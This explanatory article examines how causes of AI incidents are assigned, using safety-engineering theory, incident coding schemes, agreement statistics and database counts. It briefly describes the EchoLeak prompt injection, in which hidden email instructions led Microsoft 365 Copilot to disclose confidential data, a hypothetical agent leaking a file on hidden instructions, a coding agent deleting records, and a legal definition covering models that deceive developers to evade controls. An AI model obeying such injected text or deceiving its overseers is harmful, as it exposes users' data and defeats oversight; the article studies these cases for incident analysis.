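# Root causes of AI incidents: fixable defects and interaction effects

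## What separates a defect from an interaction effect?

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system contributed to harm, or nearly did. Examples include a wrongful arrest after a false face match, a chatbot giving a dangerous medical answer and a coding agent deleting a customer's records. Explanations tend to be of two kinds. Either something in the technology was broken and engineers can fix it, or the technology worked much as intended and the harm came from how people, products and organisations interacted. The choice of explanation matters because it affects what companies try to fix.

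The term "incident" has no settled definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, includes near-harm as well as harm. The European Union's AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident", which requires actual harm, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly requires harm too, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed. The broad definition is better for studying causes, since often only luck separates a near miss from a disaster. Deciding how to count incidents is harder, and the paper leaves open whether one failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many.

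Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from incident databases, whose editors draw mainly on news coverage. A postmortem, usually written by the operator, explains what failed, why, and what the operator changed. The difference matters when identifying causes. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) worked from public reports and note that they could not examine the components of the systems involved. They add that databases of single events miss harms that build up slowly.

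### Where a cause can lie

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft dosage instructions, and a pharmacist checks each draft before it goes out. One day a patient receives ten times the right dose.

The error may have started in training, if the developer (the firm that trains the model) used pages with an outdated dosing table. Or it may come from the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, if they make the model tend to supply a plausible figure whenever it lacks the right one. Either would be a model defect, a flaw in the trained model itself. Alternatively, the serving software, which carries text to the model and returns its answer, may have cut off the line with the patient's body weight. That would be a system defect, a flaw in the software around the model, such as its routing, caching, prompts, retrieval or permissions.

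The deployer, the firm that puts the model into a product or service (sometimes the developer itself), designs the product. It may have chosen a screen that shows the dose without the patient's weight beside it. The deployer also sets the deployment configuration, which covers the model's permissions, approvals, tools and oversight. The user may have made a mistake, such as a nurse typing pounds into a field meant for kilograms, or may have asked for a lethal dose in order to harm someone. The second case is misuse, the deliberate use of a working system to do harm. The hospital, as an institution, may have doubled the number of drafts each pharmacist must check. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list that includes data pipelines, logging, procurement, incentives and political-economic forces.

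An interaction effect is a failure that appears when parts, people or institutions act on one another, but not when each is tested alone. For example, a model and a pharmacist may each pass their own tests but still let overdoses through when they work together.

Investigators who find several of these conditions usually rank them as root, contributing or proximal causes. A root cause is a condition whose removal, according to the investigation, would have prevented the incident, and there may be several. A contributing cause made the incident more likely or worse. The proximal cause is the one closest to the harm, here the pharmacist's approval. To check a possible cause, investigators can run a counterfactual test, in which they rerun or reconstruct the event with only that condition changed and see whether the failure still occurs. A rollback to an earlier version is faster but less informative,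 because it can end a failure before anyone understands it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the ranking is largely arbitrary. Investigators can always trace a chain of events further back, Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World*, but they stop where the explanation looks familiar, where somebody can act on it, where information runs out, or where the answer is politically acceptable. Her example is the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables. The pilot landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and tried to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10, near Paris, and 346 people died. The handler may have contributed to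 the first accident, but the design changes that investigators had recommended after it could have prevented the second.

### Accidents without a broken part

The theory behind "interaction effects" is older than modern AI. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow developed it from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes four failures that combined there. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, the operators followed their training, and over half the core melted.

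Perrow traced such events to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads quickly to the others, leaving little room to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are at least understandable. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent, the dean can find another. Perrow held that some accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they will happen however hard everyone tries to prevent them.

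Perrow thought that most accidents come from the failure of a component. He called these accidents "vastly more frequent" than system accidents, and preventable. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because he saw in them large and avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) added Fukushima, whose operator admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that people knew of the hazards behind famous disasters and did not act, so these disasters were not freak results of unforeseeable complexity. Attributing an incident to complexity therefore requires evidence, as any other explanation does.

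In the accidents Perrow describes, parts fail first and the failures then combine. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that working parts can also combine unsafely. Leveson's usual example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs were expected to produce spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, and they did. The onboard software interpreted the signals as touchdown, which is what its engineers had been told such signals would mean, and shut off the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and concludes that safety "is a system property, not a component property".

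Leveson does not accept that accidents caused by interaction effects are inevitable. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that Perrow's chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, although commercial flying has a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Engineers choose how tightly to couple a design. Air traffic controllers, for example, work in separate sectors with few, controlled handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Perrow himself recommended modular designs that stop failures from spreading, so the disagreement is partly about whether to accept the lower efficiency that simpler, more loosely coupled systems tend to have.

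### Two questions inside one contrast

The lander's fatal flaw lay in the interaction between two parts, yet adding one software rule, to ignore the leg signals until the craft was near the ground, would have fixed it. The usual contrast between fixable defects and interaction effects merges two separate questions: where the cause lies, and whether a local change removes it. A change is local if one team can make it within the part it controls without anyone else having to change anything. The answers to these questions combine in four ways.

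| | A local change removes it | No local change removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The cause lies inside one part** | A script strips the decimal points from doses; an engineer corrects one line. | A language model invents references; retraining makes this rarer without ending it. |
| **The cause lies between parts** | Two shops' pricing programs keep raising prices in reply to each other; a maximum price ends the climb. | Job applicants and employers use AI against each other's AI, and each side adapts; no single firm can stop it. |

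Some defects cannot be patched. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes "impossible tasks", such as inferring criminality from a person's face. The data in such tasks has no plausible link to what is being predicted, so a better model would be just as useless and the only remedy is to withdraw the product.

The question about location is the less reliable of the two, because the answer depends on how the analyst divides the system, as Peter Ladkin showed in a 1999 report on classifying aircraft failures. The Airbus A320 has two computers that control its elevators and ailerons. If each waits for a message from the other, both wait indefinitely, though neither has broken down. An analyst who lists the computers separately will record an interaction failure, while one who treats them as a single component will record a component failure. The same problem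 arises with AI systems. The hospital's standing instructions to the model might count as part of the model or as part of the software around it. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as a single component only seems to reduce interactions, since that component combines many parts, inputs and human choices.

The word "failure" is also hard to apply to language models. Leveson counts a component as having failed only if it does not meet its requirements, so brakes that a driver applies too late have not failed. But no one has written a full set of requirements for a general-purpose language model. If a model flatters a user into a bad decision, observers can argue indefinitely over whether it failed or did what its training rewarded. It is easier to determine whether a local change would have prevented the harm, at least where investigators can make the change and rerun the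 event.

### The inattentive reviewer

Some invented numbers for the hospital show how much this can matter. The model gets 1% of drafts wrong, and the pharmacist misses 10% of the wrong ones, so 1% × 10% = 0.1% of drafts end in harm, or 100 in every 100,000. After months of good output, the pharmacist reads less closely and misses 60% of the wrong drafts. Harm rises to 0.6%, or 600 in every 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed and every test of it still finds the same 1% error rate.

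| | Model errs | Reviewer misses | Drafts ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| After months of good output | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Repair: halve the model's errors | 0.5% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Repair: restore the reviewer's attention | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Halving the model's error rate here would still leave three times as much harm as restoring the pharmacist's attention. To match that improvement by changing only the model, the developer would have to cut the error rate to a sixth of its present level, about 0.17%.

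Each of the 600 cases of harm began with a wrong draft, so an investigator who opens any one file can correctly report a model error. An investigator who compares the 600 with the earlier 100 will find, also correctly, that the lapse in checking accounts for the whole increase. People who read individual incident reports will mostly see explanations of single cases rather than of why the rate rose.

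Multiplying the two percentages treats them as independent, but the pharmacist relaxed because the drafts were nearly always right. Suppose the developer had halved the errors at the start, while the pharmacist was still alert. If the better drafts then led the pharmacist to miss 20% of errors instead of 10%, harm would have stayed at 0.1%. If the pharmacist had missed more than 20%, patients would have been worse off than with the poorer model. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) use nearly the same case, complacency that arises from a very reliable AI system and inattentive operators, to illustrate how a combination produces new behaviour. The standard risk formula lists accident scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences, and they found no published version with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They propose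 adding one, but so far have illustrated it only qualitatively, on a liquid hydrogen fuelling system.

In the grid, the hospital's problem clearly lies between parts, but its column is less certain. A reminder to read carefully is a local change, but it may wear off within weeks. Slipping known errors into the pharmacist's queue is also a local change, and its effect might last longer.

### Is safety a property of the model?

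In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a version of the systems argument to language models. They start with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malware. A phishing email reads like an ordinary email. It might mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, but the malicious content is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so defences belong mostly elsewhere, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

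The title is broader than the argument. The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its reasoning applies "less strongly" to many other failures, including accidents. It exempts material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and grants that studying models makes sense where people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. The hospital's wrong doses are close to being exempt, because a tenfold overdose is wrong on any ward. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Because the essay already allows exceptions, the reply corrects its title more than it refutes its argument.

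Raji and colleagues go further and question the assumption that deployed systems work at all. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. In Idaho, the team developing a formula for disability assistance had to throw out two thirds of its records because of errors and nonsensical data, and built the formula on the rest. Raji and colleagues argue that debates about context, values and misuse overlook such cases. In their view, society can weigh a product's drawbacks against its benefits only if the product works, and one that doesn't work has no claim to a place on the market. On this view, talk of complex interactions can become an excuse for selling a broken product.

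Their evidence shows that this happens, but not how often. They kept 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, from a repository of more than 800, and one condition was that the technology itself had failed. The period also predates today's chatbots and agents. They define malfunction broadly, too. They report that Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" pictures in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which raised the risk of false matches. They class this as a product failure, under the heading "unanticipated interactions", because designers could have built in warnings or error conditions. Leveson would probably call it an interaction accident. Both sides could agree to place it in the grid as a cause between parts that a local change, automatically rejecting poor images, might largely remove.

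The Idaho case is also hard to classify because the formula was clearly defective, but the people who reviewed appeals could not correct its mistakes. They would say that they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. Either better data or reviewers with the power to overrule the formula would have spared many claimants from those mistakes.

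## How is a cause assigned to an incident?

To count how often cases like Idaho's occur, someone first has to assign each case a few labels. The people who do this, called coders, work mostly from news stories and follow a codebook, which lists and defines the permitted labels. No single codebook has become standard. The AI Incident Database hosts several, on the assumption that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

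The codebooks differ widely, as a Canadian divorce case shows. A lawyer cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented, and later said she had not realised it could do so. Li and colleagues give such court filings two labels. "Hallucination" means that a system presents false claims as fact, and "improper use" means that someone relies on AI for work that requires professional training and does not review the output properly. They argue that the harm required both ChatGPT inventing the precedents and the lawyer filing them unchecked.

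### Four schemes

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy for outsiders, who seldom know exactly why a system failed. Coders start with the purpose of the system, which news stories nearly always mention, and work towards the technical cause:

1. Label the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition.
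2. Look up earlier incidents in the database that involved the same goal.
3. Gather what experts know about systems of this kind.
4. Infer the likely method, such as a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.
5. Look up further incidents that involved the same method.
6. Infer the likely technical causes, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after the model's training.

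Coders mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it likely. They also attach the passages and reasoning that support it. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential. That figure includes labels for goals, so the labels for causes were probably even less certain.

For the court filing, a coder would label the goal (answering a legal question) and the method (a language model) as known. The coder would label the cause as potential, and it might be that training had rewarded plausible text whether or not it was true. The lawyer's failure to check would get no label, because the taxonomy covers only technical causes. Using earlier cases also carries a risk, since a wrong label on one incident can mislead coders who look it up later.

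Coders at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, reconstruct the "chain of harm", the series of events that leads from the deployment of an AI system to the harm. They count a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the outcome. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes six mechanisms that recur in these chains, based on a study of more than 200 incidents.

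| Mechanism | What happens | Who intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as making fake nude images. | Developer, and usually the user |
| Misuse | Someone turns a system to malicious ends. | User |
| Attack | A hacker interferes with a system. | Attacker |
| AI failure | A system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output. | Nobody |
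| Failure of human oversight | Supervisors miss a system's errors or fail to overrule them. | Nobody |
| Integration harm | A working system does not suit its setting. Starbucks, for example, fitted shifts to predicted store traffic and left staff with erratic hours. | Nobody |

Several mechanisms can apply to one incident, so the court filing would count as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. Hoffmann reserves the label "misuse" for malice, so the filing would not count as misuse, even though the lawyer plainly used the chatbot wrongly. Figures for "misuse" are comparable across studies only if the studies treat carelessness the same way.

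Intent is hard to judge from outside. Hoffmann treats harm in borderline cases as unintended unless there is evidence of intent. In 48 of 200 randomly chosen incidents, it was unclear from the available information whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one.

The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a much simpler scheme. As Li and colleagues summarise it, coders record which entity caused the risk (a human, an AI or something else), whether it did so intentionally, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The scheme was designed for possible risks, but MIT's AI Incident Tracker now applies it to actual incidents.

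The court filing is easy to classify by intent and timing, since the harm was unintentional and came after deployment, but the entity is harder to classify. Coders will write "AI" if they think the invented precedents caused the harm and "human" if they blame the filing. Even "human" could refer to the lawyer, a law firm without a rule about checking, or a developer who gave too little warning.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, designed a framework for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. They sort causes into three groups:

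- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job. They include how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it read.
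- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not imply that an agent has a mind.

Cognitive errors are the most direct causes of harm, and they result from system and contextual factors. In the court filing, the chatbot invented precedents, which a coder might call an error of decision-making. A contextual factor might be that it had no legal database to search, and a system factor might be training that rewarded confident answers. These are guesses, and the framework is meant to produce guesses that investigators can then test against records. The lawyer's failure to check the precedents does not clearly fit the framework, because the framework is about the agent's conduct.

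The boundaries between these groups can also blur. An agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system, but it also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy, so two analysts with different remedies in mind can correctly assign different causes to the same incident.

### When coders may choose only one cause

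Li and colleagues let their coders record every failure mode that applied. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, allowed only one per incident, the "proximal mechanism most directly implicated" in the harm.

Under that rule, a coder has to choose between the chatbot and the lawyer. The filing came last, so a coder who goes by the order of events would choose improper use and not count the invented precedents. But "most directly implicated" could also refer to the false statements, which would make hallucination the cause. Given 100 such filings, a study with this rule could attribute all of them to users or all of them to the model, while a study with multiple coding would count all 100 under each.

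An example from Jiao and colleagues shows how uncertain the choice of cause can be. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders chose a reliability failure, which attributes the incident to the model. But nobody had to confirm the alarm before the armed response, and that gap was a more immediate cause of the handcuffing than the detector's mistake. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error "ordinary" and trace the incident's severity to the escalation procedure. They mention the missing confirmation as a contributing failure but leave it out of their totals.

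The single-cause rule has advantages. The totals add up to the number of incidents, and coders cannot pad an entry with every conceivable factor. When coders can assign several causes, the percentages can add up to more than 100, and readers cannot tell from two labels whether the harm needed both causes or whether one hardly mattered.

### How much do coders agree?

Since so much depends on judgement, researchers often have two people code the same incidents independently and compare the results. The plain percentage of matches makes coders look more consistent than they are, because some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

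κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree. pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders have to blame either the model or the user for each of 100 court filings.

| | Coder B: model | Coder B: user |
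|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: model** | 40 | 10 |
| **Coder A: user** | 10 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 80 of 100 filings, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each coder uses each label half the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Kappa also depends on how common the labels are. Suppose instead that each coder blames the user in 90 of the 100 filings and they agree on 90 filings. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, although the coders agree more often than before. When nearly every incident gets the same label, agreement is easy to reach and is little evidence that the coders can recognise the exceptions.

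Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works for any number of coders and allows missing labels. On an ordered scale, such as severity from 1 to 5, it can also count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. With two coders, no missing labels and unordered categories, alpha and kappa are usually close. In the first example above, alpha is 0.602.

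Published figures need careful comparison because they measure different decisions at different stages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents of failed interaction between people and agents. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) classifies 150 failures in products that combine models with search, tools and other software.

| Study | What the coders decided | Agreement | When measured |
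|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | α = 0.67 | Before discussion |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | α = 0.73 | Before discussion |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to include an incident | κ = 0.85 | Before discussion |
| *Compound AI System Reliability* | Type of failure | κ = 0.84 | Apparently after reconciliation |

Wang and colleagues measured their agreement of 0.85 on 50 candidate incidents. Two of the researchers decided whether each incident belonged in the study and, if not, which of three grounds excluded it. One ground was that the harm had not arisen between an agent and people, so the decision was partly about cause, but it is easier than choosing among a dozen or more failure modes. In the compound-system study, the coders seem to have reached 0.84 only after discussing their disagreements. They also had better material, since many of the incidents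 came from engineers' postmortems and issue trackers, which contain technical detail that news stories lack.

Krippendorff's convention is that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failure modes as provisional. If the incidents they tested resemble the rest of their collection, an alpha of 0.67 means that the two coders at first chose different failure modes for about 40 of the 150.

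The coders had most trouble separating breaches of social norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. In the study's codebook, each of these pairs falls within one broader group of causes, so the totals for the groups are probably more reliable than those for single failure modes. Ranking two neighbouring failure modes with similar totals would mean little.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET repeatedly revised the definitions and examples in its codebook, which reduced the variation between coders but did not eliminate it. The paper attributes the remaining variation partly to coders' differing cultural and personal experiences.

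High agreement does not make a label true either. If a reporter blames a chatbot and omits the lawyer's part, two coders who read the story will probably agree, and both will miss a cause. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the coders do not work independently. For *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the paper reports no agreement statistic.

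### Testing a cause

The invented precedents caused the harm if it would not have happened without them. Li and colleagues rely on this reasoning, without testing it, when they call both failures necessary. A counterfactual test provides evidence by rerunning the event with one condition changed. The court filing would then have two root causes, because either accurate precedents or a lawyer who looked them up would have prevented the harm.

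The test can miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same incident. Suppose an agent reads two emails, each with a hidden instruction to leak the same file. If investigators remove only one email, the agent still leaks the file, so neither email seems to be a cause. They have to remove both to find the cause.

Assigning a cause is also harder with language models because they usually choose their words partly at random and can respond differently to identical requests. If a failure occurs in one run out of 20, a single clean rerun after removing the suspected cause is almost no evidence that this cause was responsible, since 95% of runs would be clean anyway. Investigators would need 59 clean runs in a row before the probability of getting them by chance, with the failure rate unchanged, fell below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). In practice, they have to compare how often the failure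 occurs with and without the suspected cause.

A faithful rerun needs a great deal of information. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of records that investigators should be able to obtain:

- **Activity logs** contain everything that went into and came out of the model and its scaffolding, including system prompts, users' requests and web pages. They also contain reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a task, although these do not always reflect how it reached its answer.
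- **System documentation and access** cover the exact version of the model, a history of changes, and settings such as the random seed. For serious incidents, investigators may also need the scaffolding code and direct access to the model.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool could do, what permissions the agent had, which errors occurred, and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

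Public incident databases contain almost none of the evidence needed to assign a cause, such as logs and system documentation. Logs contain private data, and system documentation can contain trade secrets. Companies that could analyse these records have little incentive to publish what they find. The evidence may also be deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it.

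Without such records, outsiders can determine only part of what caused an incident. EchoLeak was a security flaw in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could conclude that the scaffolding had neither filtered out the email nor blocked the disclosure. They could not determine whether the model had confused the hidden text with the user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the logs and reasoning traces to settle that, and the history of changes to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

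Even with access, investigators may be unable to establish a cause. Paeth and colleagues point out that operators may have logged too little, that someone may have destroyed or corrupted the logs, and that customers often modify a system in ways its developer cannot see. They conclude that in some cases nobody can establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Most published codes are therefore informed hypotheses. Jiao and colleagues say that their pairings of failures and harms record what appears together in reports, and that they do not claim one caused the other.

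### One incident or many?

Coders who agree on every cause can still produce different totals if they disagree on what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody is sure when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is just as unclear when the incident ended, since many of the children went into foster care and the harm to families outlasted the accusations. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

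Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents requires an end date without defining it. A company could enter either the day it repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

The AI Incident Database has proposed calling an incident a "variant" of an earlier one if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. The idea is sensible, but editors can apply it only if they know the causes. Paeth and colleagues mention two Tesla incidents, one in which a car braked unexpectedly on a highway and one in which the software misread a traffic signal. These probably had different causes, but many crash reports contain too little technical detail for editors to tell such cases apart.

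Kumar and colleagues set explicit rules for what counts as one record in their registry. They merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate entries, which left 487 records. A hacking campaign counts as one record, whether it has one victim or thousands. A security flaw and a later attack that exploits it count as two records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about whether anyone came to harm.

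The choice of unit can reverse a finding about causes. Suppose that 100 lawyers file precedents invented by the same chatbot, that coders blame the model each time, and that the only other entries are ten unrelated cases of malicious use. If every event counts, the model is to blame in 100 of 110 incidents, or 91%. If the filings count as one incident with 99 variants, it is to blame in one of 11, or 9%. The first figure is more useful for judging how many people a fault has affected, and the second for judging how many separate problems need attention. The AI Incident Database mixes the two units. Hoffmann notes that some of its entries cover a single event, while others follow news stories that had already combined several.

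## How often do public incident databases point to the model?

In published counts, the share of AI incidents attributed to the model ranges from 15% to at least 50%. Most of that spread comes from choices researchers made before counting, mainly which incidents to include and which labels coders could use. The counts are more useful for comparing causes within one sample than for estimating how often models fail in general.

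In this comparison, an incident "points to the model" if coders labelled it as faulty behaviour by the AI, such as a false statement or a misread image. This is a looser standard than finding a defect in the model itself. A news story can show that a chatbot gave a wrong answer, but seldom whether the weights or the software around them produced it.

### The counts

The lowest shares come from samples with a narrow subject. Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another repository that people review by hand, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Failures at the use stage appeared in 301 incidents (60%), at development and evaluation in 118 (24%), at design in 112 (22%) and at release in 9 (2%). The development and evaluation group is the closest to a count of model faults, and its largest category is hallucination, with 56 incidents. Malicious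 use alone appeared in 198 incidents (40%).

These percentages add up to 108% because one incident can belong to several groups. The four totals come to 540, only 41 more than the number of incidents. If every incident received at least one label, at most 41 of them (8%) combined failures from different stages. Either such combinations are rare or news stories seldom contain enough detail to reveal them.

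Jiao and colleagues assigned a single cause to each of 1,331 child-related incidents. They attributed 779 (59%) to deployment and governance, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model or another technical failure, and 59 (4%) to privacy and data handling. Malicious use accounted for 228 of the misuse cases. In the technical group, general unreliability (128) was far more common than hallucination (47).

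Under the single-cause rule, three other causes account for 771 of the 779 deployment incidents, so inadequate oversight can be the main cause of at most eight. Those eight do not include the school weapons detector incident, in which a check was missing.

The model accounts for a larger share of incidents in samples from the whole AI Incident Database. Hoffmann labelled 200 randomly chosen incidents and found AI failure in 89 (45%), by far the most common of the six mechanisms. Another 48 (24%) were unclear and could be either misuse or harm by design. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms.

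*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) labelled all 874 incidents downloaded from the same database in January 2025. The labels came from interviews with 16 people who build products on existing models. Unreliable behaviour appeared in 440 incidents (50%), harmful or biased output in 283 (32%), irresponsible or unintended use in 270 (31%) and malicious use in 242 (28%). The first two labels concern the model's behaviour, as does a rarer one for leaked private data (18 incidents). Because labels can overlap, the share of incidents with at least one of these three is between 50% and 85%. The developers had talked about data, model behaviour and misuse in their interviews, so the coders had no label for weak regulation or an overstretched institution.

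*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict Li and colleagues. It used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the great majority of these incidents harmed the person using the system, and most harms were not malicious. In Li and colleagues' own sample, most incidents harmed other people, and malicious use was the most common failure. They attribute the difference to generative AI. A deepfake, which is a fake image, video or recording of a real person, usually hurts its subject or audience rather than its maker.

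In both studies, most incidents were not malicious. Malicious use was the most common single failure in Li and colleagues' sample, but 60% of the incidents did not involve it. The studies do disagree about who suffers the harm, though definitions may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues count people as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally. This excludes a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car, whom a looser definition might include.

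The largest count comes from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label reports from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the approach. An earlier version of the tracker attributed 35% of incidents to malicious actors and 22% to the failures and limitations of AI systems. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and these two groups still rank first and second. Both versions label about half of all incidents "intentional". The labels are only indicative, since the comparison with human reviewers in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) covered just ten incidents.

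| Study | Incidents | Labels per incident | Model or technical failure | Malicious use | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI | All that apply | 24% | 40% | All failures in use 60%, design 22%, release 2% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331, involving children | One | 15% | 17% | Deployment and governance 59%, all misuse 22%, privacy and data 4% |
| Hoffmann | 200, random | All that apply | 45% | At least 24%, including tools built to harm | Most incidents unintentional |
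| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | 639, AI of all kinds | Assigned by language models | No comparable figure | Less than half of harms | Mostly harmed direct users |
| Gao and colleagues | 874, whole database | All that apply | 50% to 85% | 28% | Irresponsible or unintended use 31% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, earlier version | About 1,200, whole database | One risk domain | 22% | 35% | Intentional 51% |

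### The mix of technologies

Li and colleagues found model failures about half as often as Hoffmann or Gao and colleagues did, although all three allowed several labels and used the AI Incident Database. The most likely explanation is that the samples cover different technologies. The two broader samples include self-driving cars, face recognition and other systems that are meant to produce correct results, so news reports about them tend to focus on their errors. Gao and colleagues give self-driving software that runs red lights as a typical reliability failure. Hoffmann counts at least eleven database entries about wrongful arrests that followed faulty face recognition.

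In Li and colleagues' sample, hallucination was prevalent among systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure for every other kind of output. Image generators, for example, more often make the news because someone used them to deceive or humiliate people. A sample with more fake videos will therefore have a smaller share of model failures, even if chatbots are as unreliable as before.

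Differences in definition explain less of this particular gap. Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure, whereas Li and colleagues classify poor training data, one source of bias, as a design problem. Moving all 25 of those incidents into the development group would raise its share from 24% to at most 29%.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving intentional harm rose every year. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

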